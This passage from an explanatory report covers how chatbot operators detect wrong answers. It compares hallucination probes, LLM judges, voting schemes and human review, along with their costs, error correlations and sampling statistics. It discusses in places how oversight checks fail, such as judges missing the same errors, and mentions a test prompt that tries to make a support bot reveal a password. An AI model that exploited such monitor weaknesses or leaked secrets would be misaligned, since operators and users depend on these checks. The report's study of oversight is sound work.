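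These figures apply to individual details rather than whole answers. A long answer contains many details, so a 10% false positive rate per detail would cause at least one false alarm in most long answers. The labels are also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in accurate text, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as errors.

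The probes detect made-up entities, which many wrong answers don't contain. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a false relation between real entities, and that they did not design it to find contradictions with supplied documents. The Air Canada answer had both faults, because it named a real form and a real fare but misstated the rule.

### Declining to answer

Once a program has a suspicion score, it can stop the answer and have the chatbot say that it doesn't know. Obeso and colleagues tried this on a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping every answer in which any token scored above a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant stopping about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and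 colleagues call impractical.

The questions were much harder than most of what customers ask, so an ordinary chatbot would probably lose less by declining to answer. It would also gain less, because most of its answers are already right. Declining makes most sense where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, as with a question about a drug dose, or where the chatbot can direct the user to a page that has the answer.

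### Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge is easier to set up than a probe because it needs no training. The software holds back the answer, sends it to a language model with the question and ideally the source passages, and asks whether everything in the answer is correct. The user has to wait for at least one extra model call, as in Nvidia's test of a model that reviewed its own drafts.

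Judges can be unreliable. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three of them the 916 answers that their detector had flagged. According to human annotations, 740 of these contained unsupported content and 176 were clean. One judge, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled 837 answers bad, so it must have been wrong about at least 97 of the clean ones. Another, Gemma-2-27B, labelled 909 bad, including at least 169 of the clean ones. The clean answers were hard cases, since the detector had already wrongly flagged them, but a second check would have to decide such cases.

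Rathmayr and colleagues asked their smallest observer model directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported. It almost never answered yes, and its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for a probe on the same model's activations. They tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

### Whether repeated checks make failures arbitrarily rare

If one judge is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several times. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper, argue that this can make failures as rare as an operator is willing to pay for. In their method, n checkers vote on each answer. If at least k approve, the software releases it. Otherwise the chatbot writes a new answer and the vote starts again. The chance that a bad answer passes is

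P(pass) = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where a is the probability that one checker approves it and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. If checkers approve good answers more often than bad ones, adding checkers and raising k in step separates the two ever more sharply. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate then falls exponentially as the cost rises.

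The researchers tested the method on two prompts. In the first, a user insists on a wrong solution to a maths problem, and in the second, a user tries to make a customer-service bot reveal a password. With six checkers, the failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6% on the first prompt and from 22% to 3.2% on the second. The improvement on the first prompt made each answer 6.6 times as expensive. The paper says the threshold was four approvals, but its formulas produce the predicted failure rates only with a threshold of three. Its estimate of one failure in a trillion, at 41 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer, is extrapolated from 100 answers to one prompt and 50 to the other.

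The problem is the approval rate, a. Each vote is a fresh random draw, so the votes on a given answer are independent in the narrow sense the formula requires. But the checkers are copies of one model, so an answer that misleads one tends to mislead them all. The proof therefore also requires that the answer most likely to win approval is a safe one, which Watts and Sokol admit nobody can fully guarantee. A checker without Air Canada's policy page would have had little basis for choosing the true answer over the false one, however many times it voted.

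The assumed chatbot shows how much depends on this. Suppose a check has a recall of 80%, and the software releases an answer only if it passes five such checks. If the errors are independent, a wrong answer gets through with probability 0.2⁵, and of the day's 2,000 wrong answers fewer than one reaches a user. If all five checks miss the same answers, 400 get through, exactly as with one check. In between,

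share missed = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

where s is the share of wrong answers that always pass, m is the chance that any other wrong answer passes a single check, and n is the number of checks. If s is only 5%, about 100 wrong answers a day get through five checks, and a thousand checks would still let through the same 100. Meanwhile false alarms pile up. Five independent checks that each flag 10% of good answers would together flag 41% of them, or about 40,000 a day.

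Using different models as checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. He then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

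Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so accuracy would be higher on easier material. But he found much the same dependence between judges in three other sets of tasks.

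Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a lower correlation of 0.21 and concluded that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

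Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this. A larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made a self-consistent error. But that percentage includes questions that the larger model answered correctly, and the questions were open-ended. The legal study counted only failures, on questions with a short list of options. So a second model can catch many of the first one's mistakes, but two models that are both wrong may still agree, which makes their agreement poor evidence that an answer is right. Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a probe on a different model, and a larger model from another developer helped most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the most overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually accurate, which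 an operator would want as judges.

Shared errors also limit the cascades that work well for harmful content. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper models built only for grading. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, so passing its doubtful cases to them improved accuracy only a little. An operator gets more independence from giving the check the policy page than from adding another model that hasn't seen the page.

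### When a second model rewrites the answer

A reviewing model can also correct the draft. The clearest recent measurements come from programming. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 problems, then had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed a set of hidden tests.

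| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts by 18.1 percentage points, and Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own work. Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse by 8.6 points, repairing 3 faulty programs but breaking 13 working ones. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find, and that Codex, when unsure, tended to throw away a sound draft and start over. Their prompt may have encouraged this, since the reviewer always had to submit a final program and did not first have to decide whether the draft needed changing.

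This evidence comes from code rather than chat. Tests establish whether a program works, but few customer questions have a comparable check. Review also added 29 to 74 seconds to Codex's drafts, a delay that a programmer may accept but a customer waiting for an answer about baggage probably won't.

Still, a reviewer could make a chatbot's answers worse overall. Even in the most successful pairing, Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 faulty programs but broke 5 of the 83 good ones. At the same rates, a reviewer of the assumed chatbot's answers would correct about 1,600 wrong ones a day and spoil about 5,900 good ones. Nobody knows whether these rates carry over to chat, but when 98% of the drafts are right, a reviewer should need strong evidence that a draft is wrong before changing it.

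### What happens when only 2% of answers are wrong

Any check on the assumed chatbot has the same problem. Suppose it has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, which are very close to what Mulakkayala and colleagues measured for their detector. Of the 2,000 wrong answers a day, the check flags 1,600 and misses 400. It also flags 9,800 of the 98,000 good answers. Of the 11,400 flags in total, 1,600 are correct, so the precision is 14%.

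The real detector had a precision of 80.8% on RAGTruth because more than a third of the answers there contained unsupported content. With the same recall and false positive rate on the assumed chatbot's traffic, where such content is rarer, its precision would be just under 14%. An operator who relied only on the published precision would expect about four in five flags to be correct, when only about one in seven would be.

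Most of the difference between the table's rows comes from the false positive rate. Recall is 80% in every row, so the check always misses 400 wrong answers.

| False positive rate | Good answers flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 11,400 | 14% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 6,500 | 25% |
| 1% | 980 | 2,580 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,698 | 94% |

Perfect recall would improve precision much less. At a false positive rate of 10%, a check that caught all 2,000 wrong answers would still have a precision of 17%.

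A stricter threshold usually lowers recall too, as it did for the harmful-content checks. When Mulakkayala and colleagues set their claim check to flag only claims with less than a 10% probability of being supported, instead of less than 50%, false alarms fell by 29% and recall fell from 85.8% to 78.9%. If reaching a false positive rate of 1% lowered the recall of the assumed chatbot's check to 50%, the check would flag 1,980 answers, about half of them incorrect, and miss 1,000 other incorrect answers.

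The operator also has to decide what the software does with a flagged answer. Withholding all 11,400 would protect 1,600 customers from a wrong answer but deny 9,800 a good one. The software could instead try to repair the answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with source text and rewriting them. All three judges found that deletion removed the most unsupported content, but it kept only 64.3% of the text. Rewriting kept 80.1% but left more errors. Repair also altered 83.5% of the clean answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. At that rate, the assumed chatbot's software would edit about 8,200 good answers a day. If people review the flagged answers instead, the good ones can stay unchanged, but somebody has to look at 11,400 conversations a day, or 2,580 if the false positive rate is 1%.

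## What it costs for a person to review a conversation

What it costs to have people look at those flagged answers depends mainly on how much the reviewers earn and how long they spend on each conversation. The cost of reviewing one conversation is

cost = w × (1 + o) × (m / 60) × k / u

where w is the hourly wage, o is the overhead (what the employer pays on top of the wage, as a fraction of it), m is the minutes a reviewer spends on the conversation, k is the number of reviewers who read it, and u is the share of paid time they spend reviewing. The rest of their paid time goes on breaks, meetings, feedback and waiting for work.

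Like the traffic figures, the inputs for the assumed chatbot's review cost are assumptions: reviewers earn $22 an hour, overhead adds 40%, one reviewer spends 4 minutes on each conversation, and reviewing takes up 75% of paid time. An hour of work then costs $30.80, and four minutes cost $2.05. Dividing by 0.75 to cover the paid time not spent reviewing gives $2.74 a conversation.

Reading all 100,000 conversations would cost about $274,000 a day, or about $100 million a year. The work would need about 1,110 reviewers a day, each reading 90 conversations in an 8-hour shift. Because customers also write at weekends, an operator whose staff work five days a week would need about 1,560 people. Reading only what an automatic check flags would cost about $31,200 a day with the check that has a 10% false positive rate (11,400 flags) and about $7,100 a day with a 1% rate (2,580 flags).

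The four minutes cover reading and judging, but not what Naito calls response. If writing to a customer and fixing the faulty document takes ten more minutes, each wrong answer found costs another $6.84. With one flag in seven correct, that adds about $0.96 to the average cost of a flag.

### Pay and overhead

The assumed wage is close to what customer-service staff earn in the United States. Their median pay was $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. A tenth earned less than $15.27 and a tenth more than $30.57. In business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres, the median was $17.68, but a client also pays for the outsourcing company's other costs and profit.

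People who rate chatbot answers for a living are a closer comparison. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays an investigation by Wired magazine, describes pay at GlobalLogic, a company that supplied raters for Google's Gemini chatbot. GlobalLogic paid its full-time "super raters" $28–32 an hour, but later hired others through third-party contractors at $18–22. The teams included writers and teachers, who also edited and rewrote answers. So $22 an hour seems reasonable for checking refund deadlines, but may be too low for judging difficult answers.

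The 40% overhead is slightly low for full-time staff. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), benefits in private industry added 46% to wages for full-time workers and 25% for part-time workers in June 2026, or 43% overall. Overhead also rises with pay. The Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) implies 21% for private-sector workers near the bottom of the wage scale and 44% for those in the middle, who earned $24.15 an hour in March.

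These percentages include paid leave, so adding holidays to unproductive time would count them twice. They don't include desks, software or supervisors. One supervisor for every 15 reviewers, paid 50% more than a reviewer, would add 10% and raise the cost of a review to about $3.01.

### Minutes and productive time

Reported time limits for chatbot raters range from three to about five minutes. In 2023, Google's contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In one task, they received a question, the chatbot's answer and a few sentences with their sources. Google warned in its instructions that such answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add to it. Particle News, a news aggregator,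 mentions timers of about five minutes in its summary of the Wired investigation.

These limits show how fast employers want the work done, which may be too fast to do it well. The tasks also vary. Fortune (2023) describes a worker who had to compare two answers about a Florida law and rate them for helpfulness and relevance, which may not require checking every statement.

Reading speed gives another rough test of whether four minutes is enough for a review. An adult reading 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary English prose, gets through 960 words in four minutes, with no time left to think or look anything up. Reading a conversation and relevant policy passages totaling 2,250 words would take more than nine minutes and cost about $6.42. Four minutes is therefore plausible for short conversations about rules the reviewer already knows, but not for long conversations or unfamiliar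 rules.

The 75% is the least certain input. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of online platform workers in the Global South, who spent 22.7 hours a week on the platform and were paid for 14.8 of them, or about 65%. If a company pays by the task, u is 100% for calculating its own costs, because the workers bear the cost of the unpaid time. Irregular hours have a similar effect. Business Insider reports that some contractors who trained AI systems through Uber got nearly full-time hours in a week, while others got none and had to check again the following week.

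The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as assumed.

| Input | Assumed value | Alternatives | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $22 | $17.68 to $30.57 | $2.20 to $3.80 |
| Overhead | 40% | 25% to 46% | $2.44 to $2.86 |
| Minutes | 4 | 3 to 5 | $2.05 to $3.42 |
| Share of time spent reviewing | 75% | 100% to 65% | $2.05 to $3.16 |
| Reviewers per conversation | 1 | 2 | $5.48 |

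With a single reviewer, different combinations of these values give a cost of about $1.10 to $5.70 a conversation. Reviewing every conversation would cost between $110,000 and $570,000 a day. The $2.74 estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even the lowest figure is more than most operators could justify for routine questions about baggage and refunds.

### When the reviewer has to be a specialist

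A customer-service employee can't reliably judge whether a medical chatbot gave the right advice. Registered nurses' average annual wage was $101,420 in May 2025, or about $48.76 an hour for a 2,080-hour year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. Doctors and lawyers generally charge more. Business Insider mentions a worker whom Uber recruited for an AI-training job at $150 an hour, which gives a rough idea of what expert contractors can cost.

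The table repeats the calculation with these rates and the same 75% productive time. The ten minutes per review is an assumption, chosen because a specialist may need to consider a patient's history or look up a guideline. The contractor receives no benefits, so the overhead is zero.

| Reviewer | Minutes | Cost per conversation | Cost of reading 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service employee | 4 | $2.74 | $274,000 |
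| Nurse | 4 | $6.07 | $607,000 |
| Nurse | 10 | $15.17 | $1.5 million |
| Contractor at $150 an hour | 10 | $33.33 | $3.3 million |

Having a generalist read first and pass on only the doubtful cases can save money. If the generalist passes on 5%, the average cost is $2.74 + 0.05 × $15.17, or about $3.50, instead of $15.17. But this works only if someone without medical training can tell which cases are doubtful. A generalist who doesn't recognise a dangerous dose won't pass it on.

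### What a model costs for the same work

An LLM judge is far cheaper. Providers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose the judge reads 3,000 tokens (the conversation, the policy passages and its instructions) at $2 per million and writes 200 tokens at $10 per million:

cost = 3,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 200 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.002 = $0.008

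Judging all 100,000 conversations would cost $800 a day. A person costs about 340 times as much per conversation.

These prices and token counts are also assumptions, and the actual cost can be several times higher. Many models write out long reasoning before giving a verdict, and providers generally charge for it as output. If the output is 2,000 tokens instead of 200, the daily cost rises to $2,600. If instead the operator includes a whole policy manual, raising the input from 3,000 tokens to 30,000, the daily cost rises to $6,200. Even at ten times the original estimate, or $8,000 a day, the judge would cost less than 3% as much as human review.

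Having people review the judge's flags costs more than running the judge. If it raised as many flags as the check with a 10% false positive rate, review would cost another $31,200 a day. Cutting that rate to 5% would remove 4,900 flags a day and save about $13,400, while halving the price of the model would save $400. An operator can therefore pay much more for a judge that raises fewer false alarms.

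### A comparison that measured both cost and accuracy

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on the same 1,500 social-media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable content. The videos covered three subjects, with 500 for each: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and models considered at most the first minute of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes flagged the video.

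| Reviewer | Total cost | Cost per video | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $974 | 65¢ | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | $459 | 31¢ | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 28¢ | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | $56 | 3.8¢ | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | $28 | 1.8¢ | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $25 | 1.7¢ | 92% | 85% |

More expensive models did not produce better results. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and had slightly lower recall. Llama, an open model that the researchers ran themselves, was the most expensive because they counted the cost of the computer for the whole time it ran.

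The two leading Gemini models caught nearly as many unsafe videos as people did, or slightly more, but wrongly flagged many more safe ones. The reported rates imply that Flash-Lite flagged about 17% of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for people. The GPT models instead missed many unsafe videos. GPT-4o missed 36% of the videos about death, injury and conflict, and its smaller version missed 28%.

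Some errors came from single words. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two mistook a "grass dealer" who ran a lawn-care company for a drug dealer. The Gemini models classified adult content about sex toys as children's content. The models were generally worse in languages other than English. But they all correctly flagged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that the human reviewer had passed.

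The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because Zefr's own reviewers supplied the labels and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The models are also at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Human review cost 65 cents per video, much less than the assumed $2.74, partly because the clips were short. Levi and colleagues multiplied review time by an hourly rate but don't report either number. If each video took one to two minutes to review, the rate was about $19 to $39 an hour, in line with the pay of chatbot raters. If that rate covered only wages, adding the assumed 40% overhead and 25% unproductive time would raise the cost to $1.21 per video.

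Images and video accounted for most of the models' cost. The text and audio transcripts cost between 0.03 and 2.5 cents per video, depending on the model. The assumed $0.008 (0.8 cents) for judging a chat falls within that range.

Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and leaving the final decision to people. With Flash-Lite as the filter, people would have had to check about 900 of the 1,500 videos, and the total cost would have fallen from $974 to about $612. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos belonged to the categories in question. The saving would be much larger for a chatbot that gave wrong answers 2% of the time, but only if the filter had a low false positive rate.

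### Writing rules, training reviewers and settling disagreements

Before people can review conversations, someone has to write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether an answer is acceptable. Writing it costs the same however many conversations people then review. Suppose the writing takes 200 hours at a full cost of $60 an hour, or $12,000. In the first year, that adds about 3 cents to the cost of each review if reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day, or $1.64 if they read only 20. An LLM judge also needs written rules, so an operator that uses both can split some of this cost between them.

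The cost of training per conversation depends on how long reviewers stay. Customer-service staff usually get two to four weeks of training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but those in finance and insurance may need several months. At $30.80 an hour, two to four weeks of training costs about $2,500 to $4,900 per person. Someone who then works 250 shifts, or about a year, reads 22,500 conversations, so training adds 11 to 22 cents to the cost of each. If reviewers leave after three months, it adds four times as much.

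Even trained reviewers disagree, especially about answers that are misleading without being plainly false. An operator can have two people read each conversation and ask a third to decide when they differ. The average number of reviewers is then

k = 2 + d

where d is the share of conversations on which the first two disagree. If d is 10%, a review costs $5.75 instead of $2.74.

Contact centres try to reduce disagreement through calibration, in which reviewers compare their scores for the same calls. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2023) requires monthly calibration at the companies that answer doctors' and hospitals' questions about Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. For national sessions, the agency wants calls that will start a discussion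 rather than perfect ones. Two hours of calibration a month would take a little over 1% of a reviewer's time, which the 25% assumed for other work already covers.

### Harm to reviewers

Some conversations are distressing to read. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting harm to the well-being of people who review disturbing material, but they don't estimate the monetary cost of that harm. Reviewers for the assumed customer-service chatbot would mostly read about refunds, while those for a companion chatbot might spend much of the day reading about abuse or suicide.

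Automatic checks can expose an individual reviewer to more harmful answers even as they reduce the total number of conversations that people read. In the invented example of Chatbot A above, 10 of 100,000 answers were harmful, and the chatbot's checks flagged 50 answers, 9 of them harmful. Someone reading answers at random would see a harmful one about once in 10,000, while someone reading only flagged answers would see one in about every five or six.

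An employer can limit this by rotating people between queues, adding breaks and paying for counselling. Breaks lower the productive share, u in the formula. If it fell from 75% to 60%, a review would cost $3.42, an increase of 68 cents, before the price of counselling. That increase is small compared with the cost of an illness or a resignation, and if an operator doesn't budget for it, its staff bear the consequences.

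### Privacy

When a person reviews a conversation, a stranger reads what the user wrote. Even a user asking about a refund may mention a bereavement, an illness or a debt. Users may also be less candid if they know employees read their messages, which makes it harder for the chatbot to help them.

The Medicare manual shows some of what an organisation has to do to protect people's information. Callers hear at the start that the company may monitor or record the call, and those who object can send their question in writing instead. The company keeps recordings for 90 days, longer if an outside monitor has scored them, and must dispose of them so that nobody can recover personal or health information.

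A chatbot operator can also remove names and account numbers before anyone reads the text. Having an employee spend half a minute on this adds about 34 cents to the cost of a review. A program can do it for less but will miss some details. Removing too much makes the answer impossible to check. For instance, a reviewer couldn't judge what Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt without knowing whether he had already travelled.

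A model can review a conversation without a person seeing it, as when Chatterji and colleagues used models to classify ChatGPT messages. This doesn't remove the privacy problem entirely, because an operator that uses another company's model as its judge sends users' conversations to that company. Adding a second human reviewer doubles both the cost and the number of people who see a conversation.

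### How much contact centres review

Companies had the same problem with telephone calls long before they had chatbots, and most record far more calls than they listen to. *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (ContactBabel, 2026) surveyed 207 managers and directors between November 2025 and February 2026. A software vendor sponsored its chapter on quality, which recommends automated analysis, so that recommendation deserves some caution. Of the contact centres surveyed, 96% recorded calls, and 72% of those recorded every call. But 73% of respondents said that a lack of time to analyse the data was a problem, and ContactBabel calls it "clearly impossible" for people to listen to every call. Of the respondents who rated their reviews of web chats, only a third considered them very effective.

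ContactBabel doesn't report what share of calls people review. Under Medicare rules, staff at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services expect each call centre to review five randomly chosen calls per employee per month for each region it serves. Reviewers score the employee's knowledge, manner and respect for privacy, and at least 93% of the calls reviewed in a quarter must pass on each measure. A separate contractor also checks calls for the government.

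Assuming an employee handles 1,000 calls a month for one region, five calls are 0.5% of the total. Reviewing the same share of the assumed chatbot's conversations would mean reading 500 a day, which would take six reviewers and cost about $1,370.

However, the Medicare rule is a poor guide for chatbots because it exists to assess individual employees. An operator that treated its chatbot as a single employee would have to review only five of about three million conversations a month. If 2% of answers were wrong, there would be a 90% chance that all five were correct.

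## How many conversations to sample, and which

How many of the assumed chatbot's conversations people should read depends on what the operator wants to learn.

A random sample measures how often the chatbot is wrong, but it protects almost no customers from wrong answers. If reviewers read 5% of the conversations, or 5,000 a day, the sample contains about 100 of the 2,000 wrong answers. Reviewers usually read the sample after the answers have been sent, so even those 100 reach customers. The reading costs $13,700 a day, or $137 for each wrong answer found, assuming reviewers miss none. Most operators need fewer than 5,000 conversations a day to measure the error rate.

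### Estimating the error rate

To estimate an error rate from a random sample, an operator needs about

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

reviews, where p is the expected error rate, E is the margin of error and z sets the level of confidence. With z = 1.96, about 95 in 100 such samples give an estimate within the margin. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point,

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

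At $2.74 each, these reviews cost about $8,250. An operator that reads 500 conversations a day would need six days to complete them. After one day, the margin of error would be 1.2 points, so if the estimate were 2%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

The sample-size formula doesn't include the chatbot's traffic, so a chatbot with a million conversations a day needs about the same sample as one with 100,000. Measurement therefore costs large operators less per conversation. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews, which is expensive for operators of any size.

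The formula works only if every conversation has the same chance of selection. Reviewing only conversations that led to complaints, for instance, would make the chatbot look much worse than it is. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how a customer-support service sampled conversations to compare a new chatbot with an older one. The operator drew conversations at random from both over the same period and mixed them together for review. After the comparison, its assessors read about 700 segments of live conversations to check that critical errors stayed below 5%. Near that limit, 700 reviews give a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the operator could be confident of meeting the limit only if the sample showed a rate of roughly 3.5% or lower.

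### When reviewers find nothing wrong

Some faults, such as advice to take a dangerous dose, may be so rare that a sample contains none. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n reviews all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, an operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

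| Goal | Reviews needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 2% rate to within 1 point | 753 | $2,060 |
| Estimate a 2% rate to within half a point | 3,012 | $8,250 |
| Estimate a 2% rate to within a quarter of a point | 12,048 | $33,000 |
| Rule out a rate above 1% | 300, all clean | $820 |
| Rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, all clean | $8,200 |
| Rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, all clean | $82,000 |

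If the assumed chatbot gave medical advice, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean ten dangerous answers a day. A single failure among the 30,000 reviews would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The groups can be topics, levels of risk or levels of a judge's confidence. Suppose 20,000 of the assumed chatbot's conversations concern refunds and fares, and these contain 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong answers. The operator reads 500 conversations from this group and 500 from the rest.

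| Topic | Conversations | Share wrong | Reviewed | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and fares | 20,000 | 6% | 500 | 30 |
| Everything else | 80,000 | 1% | 500 | 5 |

Reviewers find 35 wrong answers in 1,000, or 3.5%, which is far too high because refunds make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the traffic. The operator has to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic:

error rate = 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

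The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,140, so the gain in overall precision is small. The better reason to stratify is that the operator gets 500 reviews of refund conversations, instead of the 200 or so in a simple random sample, and can see how bad the problem is there.

Researchers can also leave a deliberately skewed sample out of their rate calculations. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests models on long real-world conversations, uses a proportional sample for every rate that describes the traffic. That sample contained only 40 messages that required the model to remember something from earlier, so the paper compares models on a separate set of 364 such messages.

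Importance sampling takes the same idea down to single conversations. The software gives each conversation a suspicion score and picks high-scoring ones more often, then corrects for this in the estimate:

error rate = average of z × (p / q)

Here z is 1 if the reviewer finds the answer wrong and 0 if not, p is the conversation's chance of selection in a simple random sample, and q is its actual chance. If a conversation was three times as likely to be selected as in a simple random sample, a wrong answer in it counts a third as much. If the software rates a conversation as safe and gives it a tenth of the usual chance, a wrong answer in it counts ten times as much, and one or two of these can distort the estimate.

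Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratifying with importance sampling to limit this danger. They tested the combination on six datasets, including a proprietary one of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels on that dataset, stratifying alone was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, importance sampling alone 4.2 times and the combination 6.3 times, which made its 500 labels as useful as over 3,000 random ones. At 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combination. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, until the researchers added strata.

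The models in these tests produced a confidence score as they sorted cases into fixed categories. A chatbot operator has to get suspicion scores from a probe or a judge instead, and the saving depends on how good those scores are.

### Letting a judge rate everything

At the assumed prices, an LLM judge can rate all of the day's traffic for $800. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using such ratings to reduce the number of human reviews without letting the judge replace people. Her design has two stages:

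1. The judge rates all N conversations.
2. People rate a random subsample of n.

A statistical model then predicts the human rating from the judge's. With the assumed judge, which catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of good ones, a flagged answer has a 14% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one about 0.45%. The estimate is

error rate = average prediction for all N + average of (human rating − prediction) for the n reviewed

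The second term corrects the predictions if they are wrong. Suppose the operator wrongly believed that 20% of flagged answers and 1% of unflagged ones were wrong. The average predicted error rate would be about 3.2%, but people would find a rate about 1.2 percentage points lower than predicted in their subsample, which brings the estimate back to 2%. The correction works even with a poor judge because the operator randomly chooses which conversations people read.

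A poor judge does save fewer reviews. Let n* be the number of human reviews the operator would need without a judge, σ² the variance of the human ratings, π the share of conversations that people review (n / N), and ρ² the squared correlation between human ratings and predictions. To match the precision of n* reviews, the design must satisfy

σ² / n* ≈ (1 / N) × [σ² + ((1 − π) / π) × σ² × (1 − ρ²)]

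The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N conversations. The second is the penalty for relying on predictions. As the judge rates more conversations, the required number of human reviews falls towards a floor:

minimum n = n* × (1 − ρ²)

In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings, and a pilot estimates ρ² at 0.70 (she calls this estimate R²). If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. The study would need at least 60 reviews however many items the judge rated, so rating more items would save at most five. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will plan too few reviews, so Kim suggests using a conservative value.

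The assumed chatbot can't expect anything like this saving. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for ρ² when both the judge and the person answer yes or no:

ρ² = (recall − false positive rate)² × base rate × (1 − base rate) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))

With a flag rate of 11.4%, ρ² is 0.7² × 0.0196 / 0.101, or about 0.095. The operator would need about 2,730 human reviews instead of 3,012, saving roughly $760, which is less than the $800 it pays for the judge. The saving is small because the judge wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, ρ² would rise to 0.49 and about 1,570 reviews would be enough.

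### Choosing the reviews by the judge's verdict

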